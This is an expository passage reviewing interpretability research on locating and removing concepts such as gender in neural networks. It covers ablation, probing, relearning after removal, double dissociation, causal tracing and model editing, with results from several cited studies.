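Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) tested the relation in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* They trained eight kinds of classifier, five times each, on two tasks. The first task was to judge whether a tweet was happy or sad, and the groups were tweets in African American English and tweets in Standard American English. The second was to name a person's occupation from a biography in the Bias in Bios dataset, and the groups were women and men. They measured the typical accuracy gap between groups within each class. They also measured "leakage", the accuracy of a non-linear probe trained to identify the group from the classifier's last hidden layer.

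| Training method | Gap, tweets (points) | Leakage, tweets | Gap, biographies (points) | Leakage, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.8 | 87.9% | 14.9 | 98.0% |
| Repeated erasure of directions | 14.4 | 86.7% | 11.4 | 97.6% |
| Adversarial training | 9.6 | 78.8% | 9.4 | 88.6% |
| Group given to the model as an input | 9.9 | 100% | 9.6 | 100% |
| Training that mixes the groups' representations | 11.9 | 54.2% | 15.7 | 76.3% |

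The fourth model had complete information about the group and one of the smallest gaps, because its training data were rebalanced to discourage stereotyped shortcuts. The last model had the least information about gender in the biographies and the largest gap. Across all methods, the correlation between low leakage and a small gap was 0.07 for tweets and −0.22 for biographies. Shen and colleagues calculated these figures from simulated points based on only five families of methods, so the exact values mean little. The individual counterexamples are enough to show that a model can close the gap while keeping the information, or lose information without closing the gap.

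Other comparisons have had similar results. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, showed that a model's stereotyped associations and its differences in performance between groups can be independent. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) compared 19 models and found that bias measured in the language model did not necessarily correlate with bias in its applications.

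*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason why removing group information often fails to help. If the information improves predictions in the training data, removing it must make predictions worse on test data of the same kind. If it doesn't improve them, an ideal model would not have encoded it, so there would be nothing to remove. Real models don't always match this ideal. BERT's last layer, for example, encoded where phrases start but apparently didn't use that information.

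### Less stereotyping with gender recognition intact

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, tried to separate the two in Gemma-2-9B. They asked the model to label 400 first names and 41 professions as male or female. Only the names have right answers in their dataset. They then zeroed the 100 sparse autoencoder features per layer that contributed most to the answers about names.

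Accuracy on names went from 87.3% to 88.0%. For professions, the score measures how far the model's answers are from an even split between male and female. It is 0 for an even split and about 0.69 if the model always gives a profession the same gender. The score fell by 6%, from 0.686 to 0.644. So for nearly every profession, the model always chose the same gender at first, and it mostly still did afterward. Cooks, CEOs and supervisors account for almost all of the improvement.

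A test on 720 sentences with pronouns gave a larger effect. In 240 of them, the right answer goes against the stereotype for an occupation. Removing features chosen on the profession task raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, and overall accuracy from 78.5% to 81.4%. This is better evidence, since an arbitrary loss of gendered preferences would not normally make more answers right. But three other ways of choosing the features did nearly as well, with 78.3% to 78.9% on the 240 sentences. A comparison with random features would help show how much the choice mattered.

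Removing the features chosen on professions also made the model's output 70.5% more surprising to another language model, which suggests messier formatting. When Shan and Mueller asked for the label before the name instead of after it, the ablations still reduced gender bias but also lowered accuracy on names. Many of the influential features responded to dates, code and technical language. Shan and Mueller interpret these features as signs of competence that the model associates with gender, but the features may partly have controlled the format of the list.

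Still, the main result shows that stereotyped answers can decrease while a model recognises gender as well as before. In GKnow, by contrast, removing neurons chosen for stereotypes also made the model worse at factual gender. The models, tasks and units all differ, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The reverse can happen as well. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Fabien, of SaferAI, describes finding a gender direction in the language model GPT-J. The method looks for a direction where swapping the values between sentences such as "but her favorite color is" and "but his favorite color is" also swaps the model's predictions. The direction also worked on harder sentences and on French ones. But Fabien later reported that ablating along it did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks, so strong control over gendered predictions does not guarantee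 control over stereotypes.

### When a concept returns after retraining

Another test is to retrain the model and see whether the concept comes back. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, did this with three small language models they had trained to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names and removed the top half, far more than in most gender experiments. They also define "neuron" slightly differently, to include other units in the model.

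They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its finds that are correct. In DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, F1 fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it had recovered to 0.915.

After retraining, the neurons that responded most to place names were distributed differently across the layers. The last layer's share of them fell from 22% to 9%, while the share two layers earlier rose from 14% to 20%. One neuron that had originally responded to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian" now also responded to "Maltese" and "Damascus". Lo and colleagues conclude that concepts tend to move to neurons that already represented something similar, though they caution that the relation is unclear.

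Part of the shift between layers may simply result from the method. The measure ranks neurons against each other, so some will always rank highest, and the researchers had just removed the most responsive ones, many of them from the last layers.

Retraining gives the model thousands of labelled place names, so it can learn the concept again from the data, and a quick recovery doesn't show that the concept was still there after the removal. DistilBERT had needed only three passes to learn the task originally, so recovering most of it in two is not especially fast. In DistilGPT2, a compressed GPT-2, F1 eventually rose to 0.507, well above its original 0.434, so the model clearly learned new things during retraining.

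The comparison with random removal is also hard to interpret. In DistilGPT2, removing a random half of the neurons lowered F1 from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the neurons chosen for place names lowered it only from 0.434 to 0.385. A simpler explanation for the slower recovery after random removal is that the model had more damage to repair, though Lo and colleagues take it as a sign that fast relearning is specific to concept neurons.

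Recovery does show that the remaining neurons can support the concept, so the removed ones were not indispensable. To learn whether information survived the ablation, researchers would do better to start by training a new probe, which leaves the model unchanged. They could also retrain the ablated model on text that contains no examples of the concept. If it could then name people's gender again without having seen any gendered words in retraining, the relevant information must already have been in the model. If they retrain on labelled examples instead, the fair comparison is with a model of the same size that never learned the concept. If the ablated model needs far fewer examples to reach the same accuracy, it probably retained some useful information.

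## What the results can show about where a concept is stored

Suppose an ablation has passed all the earlier checks: removing ten neurons makes a model much worse at telling women from men, removing matched random neurons does not, and a shift towards one answer can't explain the loss. This directly shows only that the model needs those ten neurons for the task and texts in the experiment. It doesn't show that the model stores gender in them, because they may not carry the person's gender, and other parts of the model may hold the same information.

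The word "stored" is also ambiguous. A model's weights hold general knowledge, such as the fact that "sister" refers to a woman, while its activations hold information about the current text, such as the fact that this biography describes a woman. A neuron's vectors k and v are weights, and its activation m depends on the text. Replacing m with a constant stops the neuron from responding to the text and from applying what its weights encode, so an ablation can't show which kind of information the model was relying on.

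### Necessity, sufficiency and uniqueness

A set of neurons is necessary for a task if the model fails without it. It is sufficient if the model succeeds when only those neurons receive information about the answer from the text. It is unique if no separate set is also sufficient. Researchers test necessity by removing the neurons (ablation). To test sufficiency, they can give the model a text without the relevant information and restore only the chosen neurons' activations.

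Four small circuits show how ablation results can lead to wrong conclusions about where a concept is stored. In each one, g is +1 for a woman's biography and −1 for a man's. The model answers "woman" if its score is positive and "man" if it is negative, and it guesses if the score is zero.

Suppose neurons A and B hold copies of the same concept. Both have the activation g, and the score is A + B. Removing A leaves a score of g, so every answer stays right. Each neuron is sufficient but not necessary, so removing neurons one at a time would miss both.

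In a relay, neuron S computes the gender from the words, neuron R copies S, and the score equals R's output. Removing R makes the score zero, and accuracy falls to 50% on both groups, so R is necessary. R is also sufficient, because restoring it alone brings back the right answer. But S is necessary and sufficient too, and it still holds the gender after R is removed.

An output neuron W has an activation of 2 for every text, and the score is g + W − 2. Removing W leaves g − 2, which is −1 for women and −3 for men. Accuracy falls to 0% on women and stays at 100% on men, although W carries no information about the person.

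Neuron M is a general resource that keeps any information from early sentences available. Suppose 60% of women's biographies and 10% of men's reveal the person's gender only in the first sentence. If the model without M has to guess on these biographies, accuracy falls to 70% on women and 95% on men.

The table also shows the effect of setting the neuron's activation to the value it had on a matched text about a person of the other gender.

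| Neuron | Accuracy gap after removal | Effect of swapping its activation | Does it carry gender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, one of two copies | 0 points | The model guesses | Yes |
| R, the relay | 0 points | Every answer reverses | Yes, but so does S |
| W, the output neuron | 100 points | None | No |
| M, the general resource | 25 points | None | No |

In these circuits, removing a neuron creates an accuracy gap between the groups only when that neuron carries no information about gender. Swapping shows that W and M don't carry this information, but it doesn't distinguish a neuron that passes the information along from the one that first works out the gender.

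### Dog neurons and Van Gogh neurons

In one image generator, the neurons chosen for a concept were not necessary for it. Mansi, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning*, looked for the parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that produce dogs. They measured how much a small change in each parameter would affect the match between the word "dog" and the generated image, and kept the parameters with unusually large effects. This gave 14 "concept neurons". The model still drew dogs after they switched off all 14.

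Mansi and colleagues conclude that information about dogs is spread across the network. That is plausible, but their method may instead have missed more important parameters, because it selected parameters by the effect of a small change, which may differ greatly from the effect of removal. Their "neurons" are also individual weights in the attention blocks that connect the text to the image, so each is a much smaller part of the network than a neuron in a feed-forward block.

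Switching off 23 neurons chosen for Van Gogh had the opposite result. The painter's style disappeared, but images of unrelated subjects, such as a realistic man, also got worse. These neurons seem necessary for the style, but they were not specific to it. Mansi and colleagues show example images for both tests rather than success rates, so it is hard to judge how often either result occurs.

### Double dissociation

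If removing a set of neurons lowers accuracy on one task but not another, the first task may just be easier to disrupt. For example, removing set A might lower accuracy on arithmetic from 90% to 60% and leave accuracy on gender at 95%. Researchers can rule out the simplest version of this explanation by finding a set B whose removal lowers accuracy on gender but not on arithmetic. Together, the two results are called a double dissociation. Ease of disruption alone can't explain both results, because arithmetic would have to be both easier and harder to disrupt than gender.

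Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, found a similar pattern for grammatical number. They studied an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a memory value in each unit. It had to choose the right verb form, as in "the boy near the cars greets". They set each of its 1,300 units to zero in turn. Two of these ablations had exceptionally large effects:

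| Sentence | Intact | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boys greet | 100% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2% | Little change | Little change |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2% | Little change | 54.2% |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0% | 48.0% | Little change |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0% | 78.3% | Little change |
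| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2% | Little change | 54.0% |
| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2% | 63.7% | Little change |

"Little change" means that accuracy fell by less than 10 points. Removing unit 776 harmed accuracy only on sentences with plural subjects, and removing unit 988 harmed it only on sentences with singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit.

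Besides ablating the two units, the researchers recorded the units' memory values and found that both held the subject's number steadily while the model read the words between the subject and the verb. The units' output weights also separated singular verbs from plural ones. Together, these results are much stronger evidence that the units carry number than the accuracies alone.

The model also holds number outside the two units. Removing either one barely changed accuracy on short sentences. Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe on all the other units, and it could read the subject's number for several words. When the model reached a second noun with a different number, the probe's AUC fell towards zero, which means it was reading the number of the latest noun instead. They identified ten of these short-range units, which encode the latest noun's number. Removing all ten lowered accuracy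 on the easier sentences significantly more than removing random sets of the same size. So the two original units are necessary for number in some sentences but not others.

A single shared signal can also produce the same double dissociation, so the result doesn't show that singular and plural are separate modules. Suppose the signal s is +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one. One output neuron raises the singular verb's score by s when s is positive, and another raises the plural verb's score by −s when s is negative. Without the plural neuron, both verbs score zero after a plural subject, so the model guesses and accuracy on plural sentences falls to 50%, while accuracy on singular sentences stays the same. Removing the singular neuron instead lowers accuracy to 50% on singular sentences only.

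The LSTM's two number units do share an input. Lakretz and colleagues found that unit 1150 stays active from the subject to the verb, and that its connections make both number units keep their current values and ignore new ones. It resembles the general resource in the circuit above, since it helps preserve the subject's number, whether singular or plural.

When a task has only two answers, opposite response biases are enough to produce a double dissociation between two groups. Kavuri and colleagues' "male" and "female" neurons in GPT-2 large show this pattern almost perfectly, since removing either set ruined accuracy on one gender and left it high on the other. A double dissociation between two tasks, such as naming a person's gender and naming their age, would be better evidence of separate functions.

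Neuroscientists have long debated what dissociations can show. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* notes that both single and double dissociations can be unreliable. *From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies because they have mainly helped identify the components of mental functions, rather than specialised areas of the brain. On this view, a dissociation can show that a model handles gender and age partly separately, without showing where it handles either.

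### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested lesion studies on a system that engineers understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor processor used in the Atari video game system, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

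Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining transistors, about 385, stopped only one or two games. These transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happens to need an operation that the others don't. A researcher who didn't know how the processor worked might conclude that some of them were Donkey Kong transistors, a finding that Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading". The result would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

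The same mistake is possible with gender. If a neuron helps a model connect a pronoun to a name several sentences earlier, and the women's biographies in a dataset require this more often, removing the neuron will look like removing information about women. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if researchers could isolate a single function, for instance by making the processor repeat one mathematical operation.

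In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues agree that the lesions did not explain the processor, but they also criticise the choice of behaviour, since the recordings covered ten seconds with nobody playing. They argue that researchers should first work out what a task requires, such as tracking the positions of objects and responding to a joystick, and then look for the parts that do it. For a gender experiment, this would mean separate tests for finding the relevant word, linking it to the right person, and choosing a pronoun.

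In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) focus on a different weakness in Jonas and Kording's method, which removed only one part at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a 19-neuron network that played Space Invaders and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single neuron or connection.

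Neuron 0 stood for "no action". Its connection to itself kept its activity low, so without that connection the network selected that output too often. Also removing the input that excited neuron 0 restored the network's performance. The self-connection was therefore necessary only because of that input, and removing one part at a time could not reveal this.

Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore recommend the Shapley value, a measure from game theory. To calculate it, researchers remove the parts in many different orders and average the loss of performance that each part's removal causes. In the circuit with two copies, removing the first copy does nothing and removing the second causes the whole loss, whichever copy goes first. Each copy therefore gets half of the total, whereas single ablations give both a value of zero.

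The number of possible combinations doubles with each extra part. Ten neurons have 1,024 combinations, and researchers could test all of them, but 19 neurons have 524,288. Fakhar and Hilgetag sampled 1,000 orders instead of testing every combination. They also point out that the Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes, so the output neuron W would still get a high value for accuracy on women.

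### Does a neuron store a concept or regulate it?

In 2021, Dai and colleagues proposed that language models store facts in particular neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. They tested this by raising or lowering the neurons' activations and checking whether the model expressed the fact more or less strongly, as described in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023). Voria and colleagues later applied this approach to stereotypes in BERT models. According to Martra and colleagues, Voria's team found that bias was concentrated in one to three neurons for each stereotyped relation, and that zeroing those neurons consistently made the model less confident in the stereotyped answer.

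Niu and colleagues argued in 2024 that the theory is an oversimplification and doesn't adequately explain how models express facts, according to Wang and Veitch (2025) in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*.

Turning a neuron up or down can't show whether it stores an association or regulates one stored elsewhere. Suppose the score for a stereotyped answer is r × s, where s is an association stored elsewhere and r is the activation of a neuron that scales it. With s = 2, changing r from 1 to 0 reduces the score from 2 to 0, and changing r from 1 to 2 raises it to 4. A neuron that stored the association itself could give the same results.

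Examples that go against the stereotype can help distinguish a neuron that stores the stereotype from one that regulates the strength of the model's answer. If s is −2, raising r from 1 to 2 changes the score from −2 to −4, so the regulating neuron strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. A neuron that stores the stereotype should push towards the stereotyped answer whether or not the example fits the stereotype.

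Martra and colleagues favour the view that the neurons they zeroed in their fairness experiments play a regulating role, and describe them as a mix of "amplifiers and regulators". They attribute Voria and colleagues' more consistent results to a selection method that picks only neurons that push towards one particular answer.

That explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens the case for storage because, as with NEAT, the selection nearly guarantees the test result. Martra and colleagues' own results don't establish regulation either, since redundancy or chance could also explain them.

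Storing and regulating also overlap. A neuron's fixed vector v stores which words to favour, and its activation m controls how strongly the neuron favours them. In this sense nearly every neuron both stores and regulates something, so researchers need to specify which role they mean and test for it.

### Restoring and swapping activations

Researchers can learn more by transferring activations between two texts than by deleting them. One version, causal tracing, tests whether an activation is enough to bring back an answer. In an example from Hase and colleagues, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 92.3%. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researchers then run the noisy sentence again and restore part of the model's activations from the original run:

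restored share = (p with restoration − p with noise) / (p original − p with noise)

If restoring one part raises the probability to 50%, the restored share is (0.50 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 54%. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once, so the result points to a region of the model rather than an exact place.

For gender, a researcher could blank out the words in a biography that reveal the person's gender, then restore only the chosen neurons' activations. If the model names the right gender again, those neurons are sufficient in that setting. The output neuron W would fail this test, because its activation is the same with and without those words.

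Swapping activations between two intact texts, as Vig and colleagues did with "nurse" and "man", can show more. If activations from a man's biography change "she" to "he" in the matched woman's biography, and the reverse swap changes "he" to "she", a simple bias toward one pronoun can't explain both results. The researcher should also check that the swap doesn't change other answers, such as the person's occupation. To test whether only these neurons carry the information, the researcher can swap all the other activations instead. If the answer still changes, other parts of the model carry enough information to determine it.

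Swaps can mislead too, especially when researchers swap a direction that combines several neurons. Wang and Veitch cite Makelov and colleagues (2023), who found that such a swap can act through a dormant pathway that the model doesn't normally use. For example, suppose a model uses neurons other than 1 and 2 to tell women from men. Neuron 1 is +1 for women and −1 for men but has no effect on the answer. Neuron 2 is always 0, but the model would answer "man" if it became negative. Swapping a man's value into a woman's example, along a direction that combines neurons 1 and 2, can make neuron 2 negative and change the answer to "man".

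A researcher now swaps the direction (0.71, 0.71) between the two texts. The woman's activations change from (1, 0) to about (0, −1), so neuron 2 becomes negative and can change the answer to "man". Yet neither neuron helped tell women from men before the swap. Swapping either neuron alone has no effect, so testing whole neurons avoids this error.

### Where a model can be changed

Hase and colleagues tested whether the best place to change a fact in a model is where the model stores it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. They located each fact with causal tracing, then changed the weights of a feed-forward layer to make the model give a false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden.

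The tracing results barely predicted which edits would work. In layer 6, the usual layer for this editing method, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit's success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

Tracing had little variation to explain in this test, because the edits achieved, on average, more than 96% of the largest possible change in every tested layer except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact. Averaged over all these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The main result was similar when they located the facts by zeroing activations, which is closer to the ablations in gender experiments.

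Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to the same running state, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong, but they think it shows where information travels when the model processes a sentence, rather than where a change to the weights would be most effective.

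Wang and Veitch tested the reverse inference, that a successful edit shows where a concept is stored. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. They used a probe to find the 16 heads where it could best detect whether an answer was true. Adding a fixed vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. This control would be convincing by the standards of most ablation studies.

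But the vectors came from the same activations as the probe, so they may have been poor edits for the random heads. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, the random heads were often as effective as the chosen ones, and both did about as well as training the whole model. They then tested 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched training the whole model, and none of the five had scored highly with the probe. If the same proportion held across the model, roughly 200 heads would each be enough, although 24 is a small sample.

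This is a serious problem for anyone who treats a successful edit as evidence of storage. It is less serious for ablation, because an optimised edit can add something the model wasn't doing, whereas an ablation only removes what a neuron conveyed. Removing random neurons also usually has little effect. The choice of controls still matters in ablation, because a method can make its chosen location look special when the intervention simply suits that location better than the alternatives.

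### Networks with a known location

Researchers can also test the inference by building a network in which they choose the concept's location in advance. Fraser and Wielopolski did this in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025), using small networks that compress a colour into four or five numbers and then reconstruct it. During training, they pulled examples labelled "red" towards the first of these numbers. They needed labels for only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples.

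They then removed the first number by setting the weights into and out of it to zero. The table shows how much the average squared error in the reconstructed colour increased for two versions of the network.

| Training | Red | Cyan | Lime, purple, black, grey and white |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulled red towards the first number | +0.33 | +0.34 | 0.00 |
| Also pushed all examples away from that number | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

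Replacing red with a random colour would give an expected error of 1/3, so the ablation removed red almost completely in both networks. But in the first network, it damaged cyan just as much. Cyan is the opposite of red, so that network probably used positive values of the same number for red and negative values for cyan. A researcher who tested only red, lime and purple would have wrongly concluded that the location was specific to red.

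The second network didn't have this problem because training had reserved the number for red. However, Fraser and Wielopolski trained 60 networks of each kind and reported on one of the most selective. Ablation results varied considerably between runs. Ordinary language models don't reserve neurons for a concept this way.

Researchers could also use networks like these to test methods for choosing neurons. They could ask a colleague who doesn't know where the concept is stored to look for it with NEAT's rule or Cohen's d, then check the colleague's answer. Jonas and Kording recommend this kind of validation for neuroscience. But success in a colour network wouldn't guarantee success in a transformer. All the information in the colour network has to pass through four or five numbers, while a transformer's running state carries information past each block. Fraser and Wielopolski leave open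 whether a concept anchored in one part of a transformer would stay there or bypass that part.
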